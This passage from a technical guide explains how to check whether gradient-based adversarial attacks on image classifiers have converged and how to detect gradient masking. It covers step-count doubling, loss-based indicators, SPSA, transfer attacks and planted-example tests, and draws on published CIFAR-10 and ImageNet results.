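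On model B the attack is far from converged. Accuracy falls by 2.8 points when the step count doubles from 50 to 100, by 3.2 from 100 to 200, and by 3.8 from 500 to 1,000. Reporting 60.3% as the model's robust accuracy would be a mistake, because another doubling will probably lower it again. Before running that doubling on every image, the evaluator should find out why progress is slow. The steps may be too short, or the gradient may be noisy because it comes from a stand-in or from too few random samples. A run with larger steps on 50 surviving images is a quick way to check the first possibility. If it breaks in 100 steps what the original run broke in 1,000, the original steps were too short.

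The test doubles the step count because adding only a few steps can miss a continuing decline. Model B's robust accuracy falls by 3.8 points per doubling, but the last 10 of 1,000 steps lower it by only about 0.06 points, or roughly half an image. An evaluator who extended the run from 990 to 1,000 steps, or who plotted the curve on a linear axis, could easily think it was flat. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, the curve clearly keeps falling.

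Model C passes the doubling test perfectly, but its measured robust accuracy is too high. A single full-size step leaves 58.0% of the images correctly classified, and it finds adversarial examples within the budget for at least 125 images on which 1,000 smaller steps failed. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to check that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and say that when they don't, the iterative attack is often incorrect. The code may be returning the wrong image, or the small steps may be getting stuck near their starting point. Gradient masking is another possible cause, if the loss surface close to the image steers small steps in a useless direction and a large step jumps over that region.

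For model C, the evaluator should look at the images that only the single-step attack broke. Starting PGD from the single-step result, or using steps as large as 2ε, may show where the long run got stuck. The best available estimate counts an image as broken if either attack broke it. If the long run broke 30 images that the single-step attack missed, 550 survive both, and robust accuracy is at most 55.0%.

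Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) note in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* that classifiers trained on single-step attacks can show the reverse pattern, in which one step lowers accuracy only a little and ten steps lower it a great deal. The one-step row is therefore useful for checking the longer runs, but high accuracy in that row is not evidence of robustness.

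### Comparing the same images

Robust accuracy measured on a sample of images has a sampling error. For 51.5% on 1,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.515\times0.485}{1000}}\approx 1.6\text{ points},$$

which gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. The interval describes how much the figure might change with a different set of test images. It is the wrong yardstick for comparing two step counts.

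Suppose doubling the step count breaks 20 more images out of 1,000, so robust accuracy falls from 51.5% to 49.5%. Because both runs use the same model, images and starting points, the 20 new failures prove that the shorter run had not converged, and anyone can check each one. If the two figures came from separate samples of 1,000 images, the difference would have a margin of error of about ±4.4 points, and a 2-point drop could be noise.

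Pairing also makes a null result much more informative. In the example of model A, 515 images survive 500 steps, and none of them falls between step 500 and step 1,000. Let $q$ be the share of such survivors that the doubling would break in the wider population of images. The chance of seeing no failures among 515 is $(1-q)^{515}$, which drops to 5% when

$$q=1-0.05^{1/515}\approx0.0058.$$

With 95% confidence, this doubling would break at most about 0.6% of survivors, or 0.3 points of robust accuracy. (Dividing 3 by the number of survivors gives nearly the same answer.) The limit applies only to this doubling of this attack, not to the increase from 1,000 to 2,000 steps or to attacks that use a different loss.

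Small pilots give much weaker assurance. If 50 of 100 test images survive an attack and doubling the step count breaks none of them, the true break rate could still be 5.8% of survivors, or about 3 points of robust accuracy. A pilot can quickly show that an attack has not converged, but confirming convergence takes several hundred survivors.

Separate runs, such as those Auto-PGD needs, complicate the comparison because a longer run can miss images that a shorter one broke. If a 100-step run leaves 515 of 1,000 images unbroken and a 200-step run leaves 510, the half-point difference looks like convergence. But the records for individual images might show that the longer run broke 25 images that the shorter one missed, and missed 20 that the shorter one broke. The outcome on these 45 images depends on the path the attack took, so more restarts would probably break others. Only 490 images survive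 both runs, so robust accuracy is at most 49.0%.

As a general rule, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image over all attacks, then averaging over the images. They add that in practice the single strongest attack often comes very close to this average. An evaluator who has kept the results for each image can check whether that is true of a particular defence without running more attacks.

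### Measuring whether the loss is still rising

A count of broken images changes only when a label does, so an evaluator may want a more sensitive measure of convergence. One of the six tests that Pintor and colleagues built for debugging attacks, the incomplete-optimisation indicator, uses the best loss found so far. Let $\hat L_i$ be the highest loss that the attack has reached by step $i$ of a run of $n$ steps. (Pintor and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation, so their curve falls instead of rising.) The indicator computes the share of the run's total gain that came in the last $k$ steps:

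$$D(x)=\frac{\hat L_n-\hat L_{n-k}}{\hat L_n-\hat L_0}.$$

They set $k$ to 10 and treat the attack on an image as unfinished if $D$, the share of the total loss increase that comes from the last $k$ steps, is at least 1%. For example, the best loss might rise from 0.20 to 2.20 over 100 steps. If it was 2.19 after step 90, the last ten steps added 0.01 of the 2.00 increase, so $D$ is 0.5%, which is below the threshold. If it was 2.10 after step 90, $D$ is 5% and the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

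To choose the threshold, Pintor and colleagues averaged $D$ over ten images for each model. Two evaluations that they considered sound, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, gave 0.3% and zero. Two that had not normalised the gradient gave 6.9% and 16.8%, so the threshold of 1% clearly separates the two groups. An evaluation of an ensemble attacked with only ten steps gave 100%. When $n$ and $k$ are both 10, the final ten steps are the entire run, so $D$ equals 1 whenever the loss has risen at all.

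The fixed window causes the opposite problem in long runs. If the loss rises at a steady rate, the last ten steps contribute 10% of the gain after 100 steps, and the indicator fires. After 1,000 steps they contribute 1%, exactly the threshold. After 2,000 they contribute 0.5%, and the indicator no longer fires, although the loss is still rising at the same rate. Pintor and colleagues calibrated the threshold on runs of 100 steps or fewer, where this hardly matters. For longer runs, a window covering the second half of the run is safer. A steady rise then gives a $D$ of 50% at any length, and the measure becomes the doubling test applied to the loss.

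The indicator can also flag images on which the attack has already succeeded, where a further rise in the loss does not change robust accuracy. It makes sense to compute the indicator only on images where the attack has not yet succeeded, and to run extra steps only on those it flags. Pintor and colleagues similarly repeat an attack only on the images affected by a failure.

A $D$ of zero can also be misleading. The distilled network, whose softmax was saturated, had an average $D$ of 0.00000. The loss never changed, so an attack that had made no progress looked fully converged. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still exist even when none of their six indicators is triggered.

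### Measuring how much the gradient still offers

The best-loss curve looks back at what the attack has gained. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that looks forward from the current image and estimates how much the loss could still rise within the budget. They call it the first-order stationary condition. For an original image $x_0$, a current image $x$ and a gradient $g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$, it is

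$$c(x)=\max_{x'\in B(x_0)}\langle x'-x,\;g\rangle,$$

where $B(x_0)$ is the set of images within the perturbation budget of $x_0$ and the angle brackets denote the dot product. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels with slope $g$, $c$ would be exactly the loss still available.

No search is needed to compute it. The move from $x$ to $x'$ equals the move from $x_0$ to $x'$ minus the move from $x_0$ to $x$. The first of these gains most when every pixel goes to the edge of its range in the direction of its gradient, which is worth ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. So, under the ℓ∞ norm,

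$$c(x)=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x-x_0,\;g\rangle.$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, a budget of 8, a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and a current displacement of (8, −8, 3). The absolute gradients add up to 3.5, so the first term is 8 × 3.5 = 28. The dot product is 16 + 8 + 1.5 = 25.5, which leaves $c=2.5$. The first two pixels have already moved as far as the budget allows in the direction of the gradient, so they contribute nothing to $c$. The third has moved by 3 and could move another 5, gaining 0.5 per level, which accounts for the whole 2.5.

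Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, which the formula ignores. A pixel that starts at 252 can rise by at most 3, whatever the budget, so it may still contribute to $c$ after it reaches 255. The evaluator can correct for this by using how far each pixel can still move within both limits.

$c$ has an advantage over the loss because its end point, zero, is known. Wang and colleagues followed 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images through a PGD attack on an adversarially trained network. As the steps increased, $c$ fell consistently towards zero, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. A loss of 1.3 might therefore be the highest the attack can reach on one image but well below the highest it can reach on another. Wang and colleagues also sorted the results of a ten-step attack into 20 groups by $c$, and the groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher loss.

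These results come from a network with usable gradients. If the gradient has vanished, $c$ is small even when the attack has not converged. Both terms of the formula contain $g$, so multiplying the gradient by one millionth turns the 2.5 above into 0.0000025 without changing any pixels. If saturation makes the computed gradient exactly zero, $c$ is already zero on the original image. Wang and colleagues note that $c$ reaches zero either because the gradient is zero or because every pixel is at the limit of its allowed range in the direction of its gradient. Only the second is a sign that the attack has used its budget well, and even then the image may be only a local maximum of the loss.

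Reporting the size of the gradient next to $c$ avoids the confusion. Dividing $c$ by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ also removes the effect of scale. In the example, the ratio is 2.5/28, or about 9%, and it would be the same if the gradient were a million times smaller. If the gradient is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, which is a clearer warning than $c = 0$, which could be mistaken for convergence.

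Masked gradients can also push $c$ in the other direction. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, varying only the random seed. The table compares two of these networks under ten-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

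| Training run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 10.42% |

Ten-step PGD ranks the unstable network higher, although under AutoAttack it is about half as robust as the regular one. During the unstable run, $c$ changed sharply within the same epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under ten-step PGD fluctuated only slightly. Plots of the loss around the images showed a very rugged surface. On such a surface, the gradient stays large but keeps changing direction, so PGD cannot converge and $c$ stays high.

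Li and colleagues treat a smaller $c$ as a sign of less masking. That works for the rugged surfaces they studied, but it would give a saturated network the best possible score.

In their experiment, seven of ten training runs with the default settings produced a network on which ten-step PGD left accuracy at least 8 points higher than a gradient-free attack did. A step count that was enough for one trained copy of a defence may therefore be misleading for the next, so the evaluator should repeat the convergence check whenever the network is retrained.

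The two measures are most useful together. If the best loss is still rising, the attack needs more steps. If it has stopped rising while $c$ remains large relative to the gradient, there appears to be room for improvement that the attack can't use. This happens when fixed-step PGD oscillates across a peak or when the loss surface is rugged. Smaller steps or averaged gradients are then more promising than doubling the step count again.

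### How many steps evaluators use

Published advice on step counts has moved from a fixed number towards checking that the attack has converged. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) suggested 1,000 iterations as a safe starting point and said he had always seen attacks on CIFAR-10 converge within that many at a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1. He has since marked the page as out of date and refers readers to 2019 guidance he co-wrote, which gives a looser range of 100 to 1,000 steps and recommends plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve levels off.

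One reason to run an attack for well over 100 steps is the threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. They accept that an attack with very few steps can be done correctly, but say it takes much more thought and care. These step counts apply only to gradient-based attacks. Gradient-free attacks often need orders of magnitude more queries, and more than 100,000 is not unusual, so a curve that is flat at 1,000 queries is little evidence that the attack has converged.

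Doldo and colleagues gained almost nothing by going from 500 to 1,000 steps. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their defence, HICAT, which trains a classifier to rely less on misleading backgrounds. They ran five attacks, including PGD and Auto-PGD with two losses, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, varying the step count from 10 to 500. They report that HICAT stayed ahead of the other defences they plotted, including beyond 200 steps.

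Luo and colleagues see this stability as evidence against gradient masking. It is weak evidence, because masking can produce a flat curve too. Their own results also show how little the step count may matter once an attack has levelled off:

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 56.25% | 55.48% | 55.45% | 50.67% |
| UIAT | 58.66% | 58.12% | 58.05% | 52.17% |
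| HICAT | 61.87% | 61.42% | 61.11% | 54.56% |

Increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowers HICAT's robust accuracy by 0.76 points. Switching from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack, which uses several different attacks, lowers it by another 6.55 points. MART and UIAT lose 0.80 and 0.61 points between 10 and 50 steps, about the same as HICAT, although Luo and colleagues describe them as degrading sharply with more steps. For all three defences, an evaluator who saw the curve flatten by 50 steps would have learned far more by switching attacks than by adding steps.

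### What the path of an attack adds

A step-count curve summarises many images together. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined the attack's whole path on each image to see which measurements along it separate a robust model from a weaker one. Durgule used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and trained one small network in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.1, and on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.2 (for pixels scaled from 0 to 1).

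To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD with three restarts, using a step size of a quarter of the budget.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The study recorded the loss, gradient and label at every step of the attack from a single random start, using 3,000 images per model that the model had labelled correctly before the attack. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, which ended at 0.388 and 0.440. The step at which each image was first misclassified separated the three networks more clearly. The normally trained network misclassified nearly all images immediately. On the network trained at 0.1, the first misclassifications were spread over the run, while the network trained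 at 0.2 still classified a large group of images correctly at the end.

Durgule concludes that average loss is a poor guide to robustness because the two networks with similar loss curves differ by nearly 60 points in robust accuracy. However, the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies are 72.98% and 75.26%, while the gap of nearly 60 points appears only at 0.2. Similar losses would be expected at 0.1, since the networks are about equally robust there.

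The conclusion still holds for a simpler reason. An average doesn't show how the loss is distributed across images. If 100 images each reach a cross-entropy of 0.5, the correct class has a probability of about 0.61 on every image and none fails. If ten of them reach 5 and the rest stay near zero, the average is again 0.5, but ten images fail. The first-failure step avoids this problem because its running total is the step-count curve. It therefore matches robust accuracy by construction, provided that the budget and starting points are the same.

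Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Surprisingly, at the first step it averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 on the more robust network trained at 0.2. Li and colleagues use a related measure, the average similarity between the signs of the gradients at all pairs of steps, and treat low values as a sign of masking. Given the Fashion-MNIST result, a low value may be a reason to look more closely but doesn't establish masking by itself.

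These results come from one dataset and a network with two convolutional layers, and Durgule cautions against treating them as universal. The attacks also stopped at 20 steps. Durgule takes the levelling off of the average loss by then as a sign that 20 steps were enough, but doesn't report a longer run to confirm it. Because the average covers 3,000 images, it would barely have changed if the loss was still rising on a few of them.

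## Testing for masked gradients when more steps change nothing

When more PGD steps don't change the result, the model may be robust, or its gradients may be zero or have led PGD to a poor local maximum. Extra steps can't distinguish these cases, because each one continues from the point where the attack is stuck. The evaluator needs a different kind of search or a test problem with a known answer.

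Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack that never uses the gradient beats one that does.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

In all five cases, the gradient attack does worse than it should. Any of these signs is therefore good evidence that the attack needs improving, but weaker evidence of masking, because a bug or a badly chosen step size can produce the same result.

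### A single step against many

An iterative attacker could always take one full-size step and stop, so many steps should never do worse than one. If they do, that is a sign of masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues attribute the worse result to the iterative attack getting stuck at a local optimum. The full-size FGSM run in the step-count comparison already tests for this sign.

A masked model shows this sign only when the masking also keeps the iterative attack from making progress. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against FGSM at a budget of 16/255. The network labelled 71.0% of unchanged images correctly, and 88.5% after an FGSM attack at that budget. The gradient at the original image was badly misleading, but PGD recovered after its first step and reduced accuracy to 0%.

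Gomes suggests that a large gap in accuracy between a single-step attack and any stronger one is another warning sign. Some gap is normal. Carmon and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 66.5% under FGSM and 57.0% under AutoAttack. For Zhang and Xu's model, the figures were 76.0% and 39.0%.

### Larger and unlimited budgets

Every image within a budget of 8 is also within a budget of 16, so a perfect attack can't do worse with the larger budget. Athalye and colleagues also expect a significantly larger budget to give a significantly higher success rate. The evaluator can plot robust accuracy at budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, running the attack from scratch at each one. Carrying over successes from smaller budgets would give a better estimate of robustness, but the curve could then never rise, which would hide cases where the attack does worse with a larger budget.

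The step size has to grow with the budget, or the curve may flatten only because the attack can't travel far enough.

Carlini and colleagues give reference points for the right-hand end of the curve. On CIFAR-10, changes of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale make most images unrecognisable. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so robust accuracy should be zero. The cross-entropy attack on the ballot classifiers failed this check completely on one network.

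The evaluator runs an unbounded attack by removing the projection onto the budget, keeping the pixels between 0 and 255, and allowing enough steps to cross that range. Pintor and colleagues made this test the last of their six indicators of attack failure. The indicator triggers if the attack fails on any of ten images. They tested six published robust models using Auto-PGD with two losses, and the indicator triggered for all six.

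| Model | Failures in 10, cross-entropy | Failures in 10, DLR | Lower robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Ding and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 0.64 |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong for at least one of the models. Gomes attacked Carmon and colleagues' model using ordinary PGD without a limit and succeeded on every image, so the model's gradients can lead an attack to adversarial examples. The problem was probably how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit, since its first steps are twice the budget and may push pixels straight to black or white. Pintor and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained model with ordinary PGD,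 and the indicator was not triggered.

An attack that fails far from the original image may still work well close to it. On Carmon and colleagues' model at 8/255, Gomes measured robust accuracy of 59.0% with PGD and 57.0% with AutoAttack, so the stronger attack succeeded on few images where PGD had failed. The result for Stutz and colleagues' model is more worrying because the unbounded attack failed on all ten images with both losses, and the model's robust accuracy was at least 25 points above that of the others. Of the models in the table, this one most needs an adapted attack.

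### Random sampling

If random images from the permitted region include adversarial examples that PGD missed, PGD has a fault. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 points. Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. They start far from the original image and, after each success, look only for closer adversarial examples.

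This test catches only severe faults, because random changes are a very inefficient way to move a classifier's output. Suppose the logit margin is a linear function of the pixels with gradient $g$. A full-size step along the signs of the gradient raises the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. Moving every pixel by ε up or down at random changes the margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. If all 3,072 entries of $g$ are the same size, the gradient step raises the margin by $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ of these standard deviations. The best of 100,000 random images will raise it by a little over four, or about 8% as much.

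If random sampling finds an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, that is strong evidence that the gradient attack is failing, but finding none is almost no evidence either way. If the defence is randomised, the example may have succeeded by chance, so the evaluator needs to test it again with fresh random numbers.

### Attacks that never use the gradient

A white-box attacker can run any attack that a black-box attacker can. If a gradient-free attack does better than the gradient attack, the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence of masking and recommend comparing the attacks image by image. The gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where the gradient attack fails.

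Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is a common choice. Uesato and colleagues used it to test defences in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's scores. It draws a random direction $v$, in which every entry is +1 or −1, evaluates the loss a short distance δ either way along it, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+\delta v,\,y)-L(x-\delta v,\,y)}{2\delta}\;v.$$

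It averages this estimate over $n$ random directions, takes a step and projects the image back into the permitted region, as PGD does.

For small δ, the fraction is approximately the dot product of $v$ with the true gradient $g$. Entry $j$ of the estimate is then

$$\hat g_j\approx g_j+\sum_{k\ne j}v_jv_k\,g_k.$$

Each product $v_jv_k$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the unwanted terms average out to zero. For example, an image with three pixels might have a true gradient of (2, −1, 0.5). The direction (1, 1, 1) gives a slope of 1.5 and an estimate of (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The directions (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) give estimates of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) and (2.5, −2.5, −2.5). The four estimates average to the true gradient, (2, −1, 0.5).

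Because δ doesn't have to be tiny, SPSA can get past some defences that block backpropagation. In the defence that rounds pixels down to a multiple of 8, the gradient at a pixel of value 100 is zero. With a δ of 4 levels, SPSA compares 104 with 96, which the classifier receives as different values. If the softmax is saturated, the computed cross-entropy may be zero at both points, which would still stop the attack, so the logit margin is a safer loss.

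The cost is high. Each direction takes two evaluations of the model, so 8,192 directions and 40 steps need

$$2\times8192\times40=655{,}360$$

evaluations per image. A 1,000-step PGD run needs 1,000 forward and backward passes. It makes sense to run SPSA on a few dozen of the images that PGD failed to break.

Using fewer directions makes the attack much weaker. The noise in each entry of the averaged estimate is roughly $\lVert g\rVert_2/\sqrt n$. With 3,072 gradient entries of equal size and 256 directions, the noise is about 3.5 times as large as each entry, and SPSA gets the sign right for about 61% of pixels. With 8,192 directions, it gets the sign right for about 95%. An SPSA attack that fails with a few hundred directions may therefore have used too few.

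*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used the larger setting to check a model trained with extra unlabelled images. Robust accuracy was 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, so the gradient attack was stronger, as it should be. The researchers also plotted the final margin that each attack reached on every image. The two margins were usually close, and SPSA rarely reached a better one. These results make a fault specific to backpropagation unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a misleading loss surface, because SPSA also climbs that surface in small steps and can stop at the same local maximum.

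Randomised defences are the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks, according to Carlini and colleagues. SPSA subtracts two losses, and if the defence draws new random numbers for each, much of the difference may be noise. If the randomness gives the loss a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 7, even where the true slope is zero. Averaging reduces the noise but multiplies an already large number of evaluations.

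Defences that coarsen or hide their scores also defeat SPSA, because the two scores it compares may be identical. Hard-label attacks need only the predicted class. One example, the Boundary Attack, moves along the border between two classes to find a mislabelled image close to the original. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds images about as close to the original as the best white-box attacks do, though it needs many more queries. They advise trying at least one hard-label attack as well as one that uses scores.

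### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack reuses examples built on a substitute model, so it doesn't need the defended model's gradients, and it takes little compute once the examples exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. The undefended version of the target is a good start, and a strong adversarially trained model is also worth trying. The examples should fool the substitute with high confidence, and ideally several substitutes at once.

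Thermometer encoding, one of the 2018 defences, showed this sign in its developers' own results. The defence replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, which blocks the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% on CIFAR-10 against the developers' white-box attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to reduce its accuracy to 30%, so the transfer attack had revealed only part of the problem.

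A black-box attack can also beat a white-box attack on an undefended network. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, saw this on a small CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Many of the images that survived the white-box attack had a loss below $10^{-8}$, too small for a reliable gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan fixed the attack by targeting the second most likely class, which raises the loss. With this change, robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 6.26% to 0.10% on a similar network with batch normalisation. The black-box result had correctly shown that the white-box attack was weak, but the cause was confident predictions rather than a defence.

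When a black-box attack breaks images that PGD missed, Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for something those images have in common and working out why PGD failed on them. Repairing the gradient attack usually matters more than the few extra successes, because the repaired attack may break many other images too.

### Masked defences that show few of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that the five signs might not cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues described their longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expected some completely ineffective defences to satisfy all of it. Later results support both warnings.

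Gomes ran several of the tests on the same CIFAR-10 models. SPSA used 256 directions and 15 steps.

| Model | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Zhang and Xu | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

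AutoAttack broke far more images than PGD on both Zhang and Wang's model and Zhang and Xu's. SPSA's result was within half a point of PGD's on each, so it showed almost no sign of this gap. The unbounded attack broke every image on Zhang and Wang's model and left only 4.0% unbroken on the other. Doubling the budget gave the clearest sign of masking in the table, lowering accuracy by 26 points on Carmon and colleagues' model but by only 6 and 3.5 points on the two masked ones. An evaluator who checked only whether a larger budget lowered accuracy at all would have passed both masked models.

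Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably about 200 images, and 100 for SPSA, so differences of a few points could be sampling error. The gaps of 28.5 and 34.5 points between PGD and AutoAttack are much too large for that.

Gomes also looked for measures that need less computation. One of the two that worked best was the cosine similarity between the changes made by FGSM and by ten-step PGD, which is low when the first gradient points in a poor direction. At 8/255 it was 0.48 for Zhang and Wang's model and 0.45 for Zhang and Xu's, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for the nine other published defences. But an undefended network scored 0.06, about the same as the heavily masked network trained against FGSM, so a low score is useful only for a model that appears robust. Scores also depend on the architecture, so the evaluator needs a trustworthy robust model of the same type for comparison.

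A more direct criticism came from Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They cite eight papers that treated the absence of the five signs as enough to rule out masking. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add during adversarial training:

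$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $v_i$ is a weight or a layer's output, σ is set by how much such values vary, and the learned coefficient $\alpha_i$ scales the noise.

Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes with and without PNI. They attacked each version with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, then attacked the noisy versions again with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at every step. These are the results for a budget of 4/255.

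| Noise | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| On weights, one scale per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| On weights, one scale per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| On weights, one scale per element | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| On layer outputs, one scale per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| On layer outputs, one scale per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

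Under plain PGD, the noise appears to add 4 to 12 points of robustness. With EOT, every noisy network is 3 to 8 points less robust than the one without noise. The same reversal occurs at 2/255, and on a different architecture with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The remaining robustness comes entirely from adversarial training.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues rely on the PNI developers' report that the defence shows none of the five signs, and did not repeat those checks on their ImageNet networks. Still, a noisy defence could plausibly pass the checks. A gradient from one random draw is inaccurate but partly right, so many steps beat one step, and larger budgets help. The noise also hampers gradient-free attacks, making it harder for them to beat PGD. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but accept that this may not cover every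 kind of masking.

### Attacking the model without its defence

The five signs are useful when they appear, but their absence is hard to interpret. Attacking a model known to be vulnerable is a clearer test, because any failure must come from the attack.

The simplest model for testing the attack is the defended one with its defence removed. Developers often make other changes alongside a defence, for example to keep training stable. Carlini and colleagues advise removing every component meant to provide security, keeping the other changes, and attacking the result. This model should be about as weak as an ordinary network, with robust accuracy near zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If it still classifies many attacked images correctly, one of the remaining changes is interfering with the attack.

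Some defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as the amount of noise. The evaluator can turn this setting down until the defence should have no effect and confirm that the attack succeeds, then gradually turn it back up to find where the attack begins to fail. The gradients near that point are worth inspecting.

This test can't detect masking by a component the evaluator has removed. An attack may break the undefended network every time and still fail to get a gradient through the defence.

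### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a binarization test, in which an attack has to find adversarial examples that are certain to exist. The test changes only the last layer of the defended network to guarantee an adversarial example for every image tested.

Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor $f^*$, which turns the image into a list of numbers, followed by a linear layer that turns those numbers into logits. For each test image $x_c$, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

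1. Sample many points inside the permitted region, away from its edge, and add $x_c$ itself. These form class 0.
2. Sample one or more points on the edge of the region. These form class 1.
3. Compute the features of all the points with the original extractor, and train a new linear layer to separate the two classes. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Join the new layer to the original extractor to make a two-class classifier $h$.
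5. Run the original attack on $h$ from $x_c$, with all its settings unchanged as far as possible, and record whether it reaches class 1.

Since $h$ assigns $x_c$ to class 0 and the edge points to class 1, each edge point is an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds at least one adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. Without this rescaling, a defence that relies on huge logits to stop the attack would lose them.

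The test must be hard enough that blind guessing fails. Zimmermann and colleagues usually used 999 random inner points and a single edge point at a corner of the region, where every pixel has moved by the full budget. They shifted the decision threshold to 99.9% of the way from the highest inner score to the edge point's score. If the highest inner score is 2 and the edge point scores 5, an image must score above 4.997 to count as class 1. A working gradient attack should find such an image, because the edge point is a random choice and other images in the region can score much higher. As a check, a random attack tries 200 points inside the region and 200 at its corners. If it succeeds nearly as often as the gradient attack, the test is too easy to show whether the gradient attack works.

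They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no version allows this, the attack fails the test. When one does, the pass counts only if the random attack succeeds much less often at the same setting.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. All thirteen evaluations had overstated robustness, and the test flagged eleven of them. Two of the flagged defences had not been broken before, so the researchers could use them to check the test's predictions.

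The attack used to evaluate Sarkar and colleagues' defence scored 0.04, missing a planted example on 96% of images. The code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack, which altered the model being attacked. Freezing the statistics and increasing the step count from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0. The repaired attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

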